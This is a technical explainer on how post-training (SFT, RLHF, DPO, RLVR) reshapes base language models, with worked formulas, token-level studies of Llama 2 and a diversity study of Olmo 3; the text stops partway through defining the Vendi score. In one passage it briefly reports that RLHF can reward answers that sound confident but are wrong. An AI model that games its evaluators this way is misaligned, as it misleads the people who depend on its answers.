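# How post-training turns a base language model into a measured assistant, and what that does and does not guarantee

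## From predicting text to answering as an assistant

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two broad stages. During pretraining, the network processes a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next piece of text well. The result is a base model. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into a system such as ChatGPT or Claude, which answers questions, declines some requests and usually keeps a polite, even tone. The post-trained model has the same architecture and still predicts text, but its weights are different, and so are the probabilities it gives to possible replies.

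### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which the operator sets. T = 1 leaves the trained model's probabilities unchanged, and a lower T concentrates probability on the top-scoring tokens. The software then draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

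The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is 0.18. Even a typical two-hundred-token reply has a tiny probability, so it makes more sense to consider probability mass, the share of the total that falls on a set of answers, such as all polite refusals. Sampling also limits what we can learn from one transcript, because a model that gives a rude answer once in fifty draws will seem polite in most demonstrations.

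### What a base model does with a question

A question on its own doesn't show what kind of document it comes from. *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022) reports an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the company's base model GPT-3 might continue with similar requests about climate change or the big bang. Those requests would be the most likely continuation if the text came from a page of writing prompts. Leike said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing at the pattern of a random web page.

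The question "Is my business plan good?" presents the same difficulty. The next line could be another question from the same questionnaire, a sneering reply from a forum, encouragement from a motivational blog, or a reply like one from a bank's adviser. The training text contains all of these, and a base model gives each some probability.

A longer prompt can select among a base model's voices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, an early post-trained version of GPT-3, and compared it with GPT-3 given a prefix that prompted it to follow instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and the team used the best one. The prefix helped a good deal, but human raters still preferred the largest InstructGPT to the prefixed GPT-3 in 71% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 without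 the prefix in 85%. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That figure is for one 2022 pipeline and may not hold for models with longer post-training.

Chat models now use a chat template instead of the hand-written prefix. The template is a fixed set of special markers that separate the turns of a conversation. One marker opens the user's turn, another closes it, and a third opens the assistant's. The network receives the whole dialogue as a single string of tokens and predicts the next token as before. Post-training makes assistant-style text highly probable specifically after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without the template, a post-trained model may behave more like its base model, which complicates any comparison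 between the two. Engineers choose such formats with some care. For instance, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) keeps the tool-call tags that its starting model already uses instead of inventing new ones.

### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from example answers and makes them more probable. For a prompt x and a target answer y, training raises

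log π(y|x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

which is the pretraining objective applied to different text. When the examples are instructions with responses, the usual name is instruction tuning. A mask commonly restricts the sum to the model's own part of the text. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) multiplies each term by 1 where the model is to produce the token and by 0 elsewhere, so that in a chat setting the same device would train replies and leave the user's questions alone. The InstructGPT team hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and its SFT data held some 13,000 prompts.

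SFT trains a model to imitate examples, and its objective has no explicit term that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) study an idealised learner with two Gaussian clusters of behaviour, one old and one new. They prove that training only on new examples drives the weight of the old cluster to zero, even when the learner already represents both clusters correctly. Language models are much more complex than this learner, and developers stop training well before any such limit, so the theorem is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size in a real training run.

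For many prompts people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Preference training uses such judgements. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect the judgements, fit a reward model to them and then train the language model against it. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. The reward model, a separate network, learned to output a number r(x,y) for each reply by minimising, over pairs,

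−log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) )

Here y_w is the preferred reply, y_l is the other one, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) converts a gap in reward into a probability of preference. A gap of 0 gives 0.5 and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. The language model then generated replies to 31,000 prompts, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the model's weights to raise the reward its replies received.

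The reward represents evaluators' approval. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) warn that training can exploit the difference between what is good and what evaluators rate highly, such as when an answer sounds confident but is wrong. Evaluators also don't always approve of the same answers, and InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

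### The optimum of preference training

If training maximised expected reward and nothing else, the ideal result would be a poor language model. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, it would put all its probability on the single best-scoring text, or on several if they tie. RLHF therefore usually charges the model for moving away from a reference model π0:

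J(π) = E_{y∼π}[ r(x,y) ] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π0)

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the model π produces. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D_KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ]

It equals zero when the two models assign the same probability to every answer and is positive otherwise. It is asymmetric because the average is taken over answers from π. The positive number β sets how strongly distance is penalized.

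This objective has an exact maximum, and a few lines of algebra find it. Both terms are averages over π, so they combine into one sum:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x) / ( π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ]

The expression π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because its values need not add up to one. Call their sum Z(x), divide by it, and name the result π*:

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

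Substituting π* into the sum gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is at its best, zero, only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore

π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

where x is the prompt, y a complete answer, π0(y|x) the probability of that answer under the reference model, r(x,y) its reward, and ∝ means "proportional to", with Z(x) as the constant that restores a total of one. Each answer keeps its old probability as a starting point, and its reward multiplies that probability up or down.

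Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the factor exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. On this reading, preference training re-weights the kinds of text that the base model already produces. In InstructGPT, the reference was the model after SFT, so the prior was a base model that demonstrations had already reshaped.

Suppose there are only four possible replies to "Is my business plan good?", with the invented base probabilities and rewards below. The last three columns give the optimum at three values of β.

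| Reply | Base probability | Reward | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissive | 0.30 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Gushing | 0.30 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Measured | 0.10 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Off-topic | 0.30 | −2 | 0.08 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |

At β = 1 the multipliers are e^0, e^1, e^3 and e^−2, which give weights of 0.30, 0.82, 2.01 and 0.04, or about 3.16 in total. The measured reply, which began as the least likely of the four, now has a probability of 2.01/3.16, or about 0.63. At β = 0.5 its probability reaches about 0.94. At β = 2 the gushing reply is still more likely, because the measured reply's smaller multiplier doesn't make up for its lower starting probability. The average reward rises from 0 under the base model to 2.14 at β = 1, with a KL divergence of 0.98. Halving β adds another 0.74 of reward and roughly doubles the divergence.

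Nothing in the formula inherently favours a measured tone. Swapping the rewards of the gushing and measured replies would give the gushing reply a probability of 0.91 at β = 1. Adding 10 to all four rewards would leave the probabilities unchanged, because Z(x) cancels the increase.

A fifth reply with a base probability of zero would stay at zero under any finite reward, because zero times any multiplier is zero. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, adds that neural language models rarely assign an exact zero, though the probability of a long sequence can be extremely small. For a method that learns from samples, the effect is much the same, because an answer has to appear in the samples to receive a reward.

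Each row of the table stands for thousands of wordings. The calculation still holds because answers with equal rewards have equal multipliers, so they keep the ratio they had under the base model, as Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) note in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*.

### Preferences without a reward model, and rewards without preferences

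Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[ π*(y|x) / π0(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

When two answers respond to the same prompt, the Z(x) terms cancel in the difference between their rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) puts that difference into the reward model's loss and trains the language model on it directly:

−log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π0(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π0(y_l|x) ] )

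Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs the model still ranks incorrectly. It needs no separate reward model or fresh samples, but it learns only from the pairs in its data set, which may not resemble what the model later writes.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that is consistent with viewing the reference model as a prior. The researchers first used SFT to give copies of the base model Llama-3.1-8B different partisan leanings on survey questions. They then trained each copy further on corpora that mixed the majority answers of Democrats and Republicans in varying proportions. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced corpus removed the leaning, whatever it had been. DPO on a balanced corpus left the copies close to where they had started, and it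 removed an extreme leaning only when a clear majority of the answers opposed that leaning.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check replaces human judgement. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists unit tests, answer verifiers and theorem provers among the possible checkers. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a mathematical answer a reward of +1 if it matches the known result and −1 otherwise.

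GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for RLVR, samples several answers to the same question and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If one answer in four is right, it scores about +1.73 and each wrong answer scores about −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every score is zero and the group has no effect.

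The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with SFT and then RLVR. The report explains that RLVR was chosen over RLHF because a program could check the answer to every prompt in the training set, which removed the need for a noisy reward model. No comparable program exists for tact or balance. A checker that looks only at the final number gives a correct solution the same score whether it is curt or courteous, so any effect RLVR has on a model's tone is indirect.

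### How far real training follows the formula

Real training only approximates π*. Nobody can list every possible answer, so PPO and GRPO work from small samples and take limited steps. Nicolicioiu and colleagues also observe that developers rarely train to convergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats the Bayesian result as a limiting case that only suggests what happens in practice.

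Some current recipes also drop the KL term. *DAPO* omits it, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) sets β to zero because the penalty brought no improvement. Taken literally, the formula then predicts the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe, with a loss of variety that *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to the reward objective itself. A short training run may end before the model collapses. The LLMs-as-judges study found its best models after only 100 to 200 training steps, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that stopping early restrains a model much as an explicit penalty does. For these recipes, the formula still predicts fairly well which answers become more or less likely, but it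 is less reliable for their final probabilities.

### From outputs to internal computation

All of these objectives score outputs, which may be the tokens of a demonstration, a sampled reply, or a pair of replies. Training then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the score, working backwards through the network, and adjusts weights in many layers at once. It changes the internal computation only because the outputs depend on it. Two networks that assign the same probabilities to every answer have the same loss, so similar outputs can come from different internal mechanisms.

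To study a model's internals, researchers start from its activations, the numbers it computes at a given layer and token. These numbers form a vector h. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from h, such as whether a statement is true. It is often a direction w in activation space, with the product w·h as its score. An accurate probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not whether or how the model uses it. The readout is the way the model turns that information into an answer, and training can change the readout while leaving the information where it was.

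Steering tests whether a direction in the activations causally affects the model's output. The experimenter adds a multiple of a chosen direction v to the activations, so that h becomes h + αv, and observes how the output changes. If adding a supposed "politeness" direction makes replies more polite, the direction has some influence on politeness. It may also influence other things, and a large α can push the network into states that never arise in ordinary use.

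Interventions of this kind can distinguish models that give similar answers. Liu and colleagues compared models whose final answers leaned Republican but whose training had differed. In their two-stage runs, a steering method changed 6% of answers when the first stage had leaned Republican and 16% when it had been neutral. They sorted models into broad bands, so part of the gap may reflect stronger final leanings in the first group. Even so, the answers alone would not have shown how easily steering could change them. Ouyang and colleagues faced a related limit with InstructGPT. They could check whether its statements were true but not whether they matched what the model "believed", so they reported truthfulness and did not claim to measure honesty.

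Suppose a post-trained model gives a measured reply about the business plan where its base model would often have given gushing praise. Four questions help to establish what has happened. The first is which probabilities moved, and answering it takes many samples, or the token probabilities themselves, from the models before and after training. The second is what changed inside the model. Probes and steering provide evidence about this, which cannot be determined from the outputs alone. The third is what in the training caused the change. Demonstrations, raters' preferences and an automatic check can all push in the same direction, and separating their effects usually requires checkpoints from between the stages or a controlled training run. The fourth is where the effect stops holding. A different template, a longer conversation, a hostile prompt or a task with tools may each fall outside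 the situations in which the model's answers were scored during training.

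## Llama 2 before and after chat training, compared token by token

In 2023, Meta released Llama 2 as a base model and a chat model trained further with SFT and RLHF. Anyone could download both and run them side by side, which made them convenient for studying which probabilities post-training changes. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared the two token by token. Both models are long out of date, but other researchers have reused the method on newer ones, and arguments about how deeply post-training changes a model still tend to start from the paper's result.

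### Ranking the assistant's words

The chat model first answers a question by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step. The base model is then given the question and the first t − 1 tokens of that answer, and computes its own probabilities for position t. Lin and colleagues called the position unshifted if the chat model's token ranked first by the base model's probabilities, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

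Across 1,000 test questions, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens ranked first under the base model and 92.2% ranked in its top three. For three pairs of models with about seven billion weights each, the researchers put the shifted share at 5% to 7%, slightly below the 7.8% those averages imply. The pairs were Llama 2 and its chat version; Llama 2 and Vicuna, a chat model that outside developers had made from it with SFT alone; and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral. The shifted share was low whether or not the training had included RLHF.

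The shifted tokens mostly set the tone or organised the reply. "Thank", "Hello" and "glad" open an answer politely, "Here" introduces a list, and "Rem" is the start of "Remember" in a closing reminder. Words of caution and refusal, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry", also shifted often. Tokens that stated facts mostly did not shift. In one answer about dogs, "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight and length were all unshifted.

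The two models differed most at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's chosen token ranked on average among the base model's five most likely, and towards the end the base model's probability for it could be close to 1. The opening matters especially for refusals, because a reply that begins with an apology usually becomes a refusal.

### What the ranking leaves out

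By token 50, the base model's prediction follows 49 tokens of polite, orderly prose, and a good predictor of text will continue in the same manner. If a reply about the business plan opens with "That depends on a few things. First", a forum-style sneer is unlikely to come next, even from a model that would often have produced one from the question alone. When the base and chat models agree late in an answer, it may be because post-training changed little at that point, or because the assistant's earlier words had already made that style likely. The ranking cannot distinguish these explanations. The effect of earlier words can be strong. Lin and colleagues found that a base model fluently completed an answer after the prefix "Thank you for asking! The".

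A few shifted tokens can also make the complete answer very unlikely, because probabilities multiply. Take a 200-token reply in which the base model gives five shifted tokens a probability of 0.05 each and, to keep the sum simple, gives every other token a probability of 1. Only 2.5% of the positions are shifted, yet the probability of the whole reply is

0.05^5 ≈ 0.0000003

or about 3 in 10 million.

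Ranks can hide large changes at the other 195 positions too. If the base model gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.9 and the chat model gives each 0.99, all of them count as unshifted. Yet their joint probability is about 0.14 under the chat model and about one in a billion under the base model. These figures are for one exact wording, and a base model could write a great many other measured replies, so they don't give the total probability of a measured reply. They do show that "92% in the top three" is compatible with a very large change in what a user sees.

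The KL divergence from the previous section links single tokens to whole answers, because it splits into a sum over positions:

D_KL(π ‖ π0) = E_{y∼π} [ Σ_t D_KL( π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π0(·|x, y_<t) ) ]

Here π is the chat model, π0 is the base model, and y_<t is the part of the answer before position t. The average covers answers that the chat model writes, so replies it has stopped writing barely affect it. If training removed replies that made up half of the base model's probability and kept the rest in their old proportions, this divergence would be log 2, about 0.69, regardless of what the removed replies contained.

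Finding what lost probability requires scoring the base model's own text as well. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does this for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, before and after on-policy distillation, in which a model writes answers and learns from the probabilities a teacher model gives to its tokens. The paper scores 1.84 million tokens in total. Log probability changed by more than 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability, for 8.5% of tokens in the trained model's answers and 7.1% in the base model's answers. The shifts in the base model's answers tended to be downward, so training had made many of its own choices less likely, which a test on the trained model's text alone would largely miss. The Llama 2 comparison doesn't include a test on the base model's text, so it gives a fair picture of what the assistant gained but is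 a poor guide to which other voices became less likely.

### Prompts and nudges in place of training

If context determines so much of what a model selects, a suitable prompt might turn a base model into a passable assistant without further training. Lin and colleagues built such a prompt, called URIAL, from a system prompt and three example exchanges, 1,011 tokens in total. The system prompt described a helpful, polite and honest assistant. The example answers opened by engaging with the question, listed their points where that suited the subject, and closed with a short summary. In one example, the user asked for the best way to torture a friend who had stolen money, and the answer offered comfort and constructive suggestions and plainly stated the ethical problem.

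OpenAI's GPT-4 graded replies to 800 ordinary instructions on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, scoring each from 1 to 5. ChatGPT graded replies to 200 hostile or harmful prompts for safety. The averages below cover all six scores.

| Model and score | Base model, plain template | Base model, URIAL prompt | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, average | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
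| Llama 2 7B, safety | 1.57 | 4.29 | 5.00 |
| Llama 2 70B, average | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Llama 2 70B, safety | 1.50 | 4.96 | 5.00 |

With the prompt, the base Mistral 7B scored 4.63, compared with 4.44 for the company's own instruction-tuned model. Ordinary examples, without the restyled answers or the system prompt, took Llama 2 7B only to 3.18, so much of the gain came from showing the model how an assistant sounds. Prompting did better here against tuned models than it had when GPT-3 with a prefix was compared with InstructGPT, but the newer base models were stronger and the main judge was now GPT-4 instead of people. The automatic judgements agreed with human comparisons of paired answers 87.8% of the time. Lin and colleagues did not recommend the prompt as a general replacement for training, and thought that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need training.

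In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) repeated the token analysis on larger models and found that base models tend to be uncertain where they disagree with their chat versions. They tested Llama 2 70B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Where the base model's top token had a probability below 0.1, the chat model chose a different token more than 90% of the time. Only 11% of positions had a top probability below 0.5, but they included over 80% of the shifted positions.

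The researchers then let the base model write, and whenever its top probability fell below a threshold, they inserted a word from a much smaller chat model. Llama 2 70B alone averaged 33.8% on eleven benchmarks, and the 7B chat model averaged 42.5%. Together they averaged 57.9%, compared with 56.7% for the 70B chat model. The same method raised the average of Google's Gemma 2 27B base model from 12.4% to 70.3%, compared with 74.4% for its chat version. The insertions affected around 10% of the tokens.

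This experiment partly answers the objection to the ranking method, because the base model now continues text that it has mostly written itself. In the arithmetic tasks, Fei and colleagues scored the last number in each response, so a base model that solved a problem and then went on to another could be marked wrong. The small chat model also determined when an answer ended, so part of the gain may come simply from stopping in time.

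### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin and colleagues took their results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had proposed earlier the same year. According to this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training.

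In the formula for the optimum of preference training, reward only re-weights answers that the reference model already produces. Re-weighting can change far more than format, so the formula alone doesn't establish the hypothesis. If a base model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts and the trained model solves it nine times in ten, that is also re-weighting, and few people would call it superficial. The dispute is about how much training changes the probabilities of answers, and on which tasks.

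Zhou and colleagues tested the corollary by training the 65-billion-weight version of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, on 1,000 examples without preference training. They chose varied prompts but kept the answers close to a single assistant-like style. On 300 test prompts, human raters judged the resulting model, LIMA, equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had gone through RLHF. LIMA was weaker on safety, and its training set contained only 13 prompts with some toxic or malicious content. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten that had malicious intent.

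Most of these tests reward conversation. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, turned to tasks with checkable answers and trained Llama and Mistral base models on growing numbers of examples, up to 10,000. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

Each tenfold increase in data then multiplies the score by the same factor. If b were 5, the factor would be about 1.6. This pattern must break down as accuracy nears 100%, but within the tested range scores kept rising past a few hundred examples, where the hypothesis would lead one to expect them to level off.

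The same researchers sorted the wrong answers by type. Format errors had mostly disappeared with 100 training examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew to thousands. This supports the part of the hypothesis about style but counts against the claim that capabilities are complete before post-training.

Raghavendra and colleagues also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the LIMA study's instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time. GPT-4o did favour the task-trained copy on questions that required combining several facts, so its preferences were not misleading on every task. Still, the mathematics result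 weakens any evidence that rests on an overall preference score, including much of the original support for the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

### How much the output layer can do

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the superficial part directly. A language model first turns the text so far, x_t, into a final vector of activations f(x_t). A matrix W, the output layer, then converts that vector into a score for each token. The researchers left f in the Llama 2 base model as it was and learned only a correction ΔW to the output layer:

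scores = (W + ΔW) · f(x_t)

They fitted ΔW to minimize the KL divergence between the corrected base model's token probabilities and the chat model's. Everything the corrected model can do relies on internal activations produced by pretraining alone.

On tests of toxic and harmful responses, the correction recovered all of the chat model's improvement. The 7B base model's score for harmful responses fell from 0.66 to 0, matching the chat model's. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, the correction recovered 78% of the improvement on average across the 7B and 13B models. On GSM8K, it recovered 58%. The fit was nearly perfect for about the first ten tokens of an answer and looser after that.

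One problem was to find the price of several dozen pastries. The base model just added up the prices per dozen. With the corrected output layer, it opened with "To find the total cost", and this new style led it to multiply each price by the right quantity. It then made a mistake in adding 204, 160 and 330, and got 894. The chat model got the correct total, 694.

This is stronger evidence about tone and refusal than the token ranking. It shows that the base model's final activations already contain enough information to pick the assistant's wording, so changing the readout is enough. Meta's training may have worked differently, since it could adjust every layer.

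Simpler substitutes for chat training did poorly on the same tests. The URIAL prompt raised Llama 2 7B's score on GSM8K from 3.7% to only 4.9%, while the chat model reached 23.0%. Training the 7B model on LIMA's thousand well-written answers raised its score for harmful responses from 0.66 to 0.84. The training had made the model more willing to follow instructions, apparently including harmful ones.

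### A definition in bits

Part of the disagreement came from words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", which the LIMA study had left undefined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a length. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it has access to θ

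The hypothesis is then that a short program can do many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one, provided it can call on a pretrained model. The program's length includes any prompt, training examples or small set of additional weights it contains, but not the pretrained model or standard software libraries. Prompting, LIMA-style training and small weight updates are therefore different ways of writing a short program, so one can compare their lengths in bits instead of treating them as separate arguments for the hypothesis.

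One program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the base model Olmo 3 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, to 72.2% on GSM8K. None of the base models had exceeded 29.6% without help. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's score on a standard measure of English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4.

The short lengths fit with the tiny probabilities calculated earlier. Specifying a token of probability p takes about −log2 p bits, so the five tokens at 0.05 take about 22 bits in total. The base model would write that reply about once in three million attempts, yet a very brief hint could single it out. A prompt is more efficient still, because it is written once and then applies to every question.

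Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, and 25 million on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that can be checked automatically. For the post-trained version, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. Post-training had cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 500 on GSM8K and 2,500 on IFEval. It also raised the best GSM8K score for SmolLM3, a smaller open model, from 58.4% to 82.8%.

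This version of the hypothesis is compatible with the power-law results, because a task may need few bits for a good score and many for an excellent one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that retraining only the output layer for GSM8K gave neither short programs nor high accuracy. They see no reason to equate "superficial" with what a single layer can read out.

Their definition also has weaknesses. Nobody can compute the true shortest program, so every measured length is an upper bound, and a cleverer prompt might shrink the gap between base and post-trained models. Both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain some of the drop, so the researchers tested two more tasks to separate out that effect. The definition sets no threshold for "short" or "high", so it is hard to say what result would refute it. It also applies only to tasks with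 a scoring function, and there is no agreed scoring function for a measured tone, although the success of a 1,011-token prompt suggests that the assistant's manner takes few bits to specify.

### When the training rewards correct answers

Llama 2's chat training aimed at conversation, but newer models also learn from tasks with checkable answers. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic reasoning problems, using either SFT or the reinforcement-learning method GRPO, and sorted the models' tokens into the same three categories. After SFT, 78.9% of tokens were unshifted, 15.6% marginal and 5.5% shifted. After GRPO, the shares were 95.1%, 4.8% and 0.2%. The words that shifted under SFT included "requested", "allowed" and "grid", which echo the phrasing of the training problems. Under GRPO, the shifted words were more often about calculation, such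 as "count" and "sum".

The starting models in this experiment had already been instruction-tuned, so the figures describe a later stage of training than the Llama 2 ones. Llama 2's training turned a base model into a chat model, while the SFT run taught an existing assistant to work through puzzles, yet both left a little under 80% of tokens unshifted. This is a limitation of the method, since the share of unshifted tokens alone does not show what kind of change took place. The SFT and GRPO results are also hard to compare directly, because the SFT run took about 1,500 steps and the GRPO run took 190, at a fifth of the SFT learning rate.

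A small share of shifted tokens can still determine whether an answer is right. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR. The token probabilities had barely changed at more than 83% of positions in one version and more than 98% in the other. SFT on the same base model changed the probabilities at a much larger share of positions.

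The team then let the base model answer problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and drew the next token from the more lightly changed RLVR model wherever the two models differed strongly. About 38 substitutions per answer, under 4% of the tokens, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, matching the trained model. Inserting about 29 base-model tokens per answer into the trained model's output lowered its accuracy to 8%, though most of those tokens looked reasonable. Unlike the Llama 2 ranking, these experiments provide causal evidence, and they show that changing a few tokens can change accuracy substantially. Whether such training adds ability is a separate dispute. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that GRPO mostly re-weighted the base model's leading candidates, while another method often promoted tokens that the base model had given a probability below 0.001.

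Models trained to reason at length also break the pattern of early disagreement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, compared a 32-billion-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with Qwen base and chat models of 1.5 billion weights. The top choices differed at many of the first positions. The rate of disagreement then fell to about 0.2, but rose again to about 0.3 and stayed there. Much of this was at the start of sentences, on words like "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Size does not seem to explain the disagreement, because a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on similar data, agreed closely with the large one throughout.

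Words like "wait" and "perhaps" look like matters of style, so Li and colleagues tried having a large reasoning model supply them for a small model. The large model wrote at least the first 25 tokens of each sentence, and the small model finished it. When the small model was also a reasoning model, the pair solved 20 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (66.7%), as many as the large model did alone. With a small chat model instead, the pair solved 12 (40%), even though the large model wrote 81% of the tokens. Thirty problems is a small sample, but the result suggests that the ends of the sentences held some of the reasoning, which the small chat model could not supply.

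## Olmo 3: where the variety of answers is lost

The Llama 2 comparison followed a single answer to each question, so it couldn't show how many different answers a model would give to the same question. A model asked ten times for a story about a lighthouse might write ten different stories, or it might reword the same story each time. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) calls the second outcome mode collapse, in which a post-trained model puts a disproportionate share of its probability on a narrow range of answers even though many others would be valid.

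*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures the loss of variety stage by stage in Olmo 3. The Allen Institute for AI had published the model's weights from each stage of training, along with the training data, so the researchers could see when the variety disappeared and compare models that had gone through the same kinds of training on different data.

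### Three lines of training from one base model

The study covers 13 checkpoints, or saved versions of a model's weights, each with about seven billion weights. One is the base model, and the other 12 belong to three lines of training.

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data was about 2.3 million reasoning traces generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. After SFT, the models went through DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then RLVR with a variant of GRPO that had no KL penalty.

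The Instruct models answer directly. They went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in the same order as the Think models, but their 2.2 million SFT examples came from a wider range of sources and left out the reasoning traces. Their SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT, rather than from the base model.

The developers trained the six RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. The rewards were for mathematics, code, instruction following or general tasks.

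Karouzos and colleagues gave every model prompts from 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about values, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6. They removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring the answers, so the results describe only the final answers.

### Counting different answers

The main measure of semantic diversity uses a separate network that turns each answer into a vector e of length one, called an embedding. Answers with similar meanings should get similar vectors. For K answers to one prompt, the average distance between pairs is

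D = 1 − [ 2 / (K(K−1)) ] · Σ_{i<j} e_i · e_j

It is 0 if all the vectors coincide and close to 1 if the answers have nothing in common.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers. It takes the K-by-K table of values e_i · e_j, divides it by K, and finds the eigenvalues λ_i of the resulting matrix, which add up to one. The score is

V = exp( −Σ_i λ_i log λ_i )

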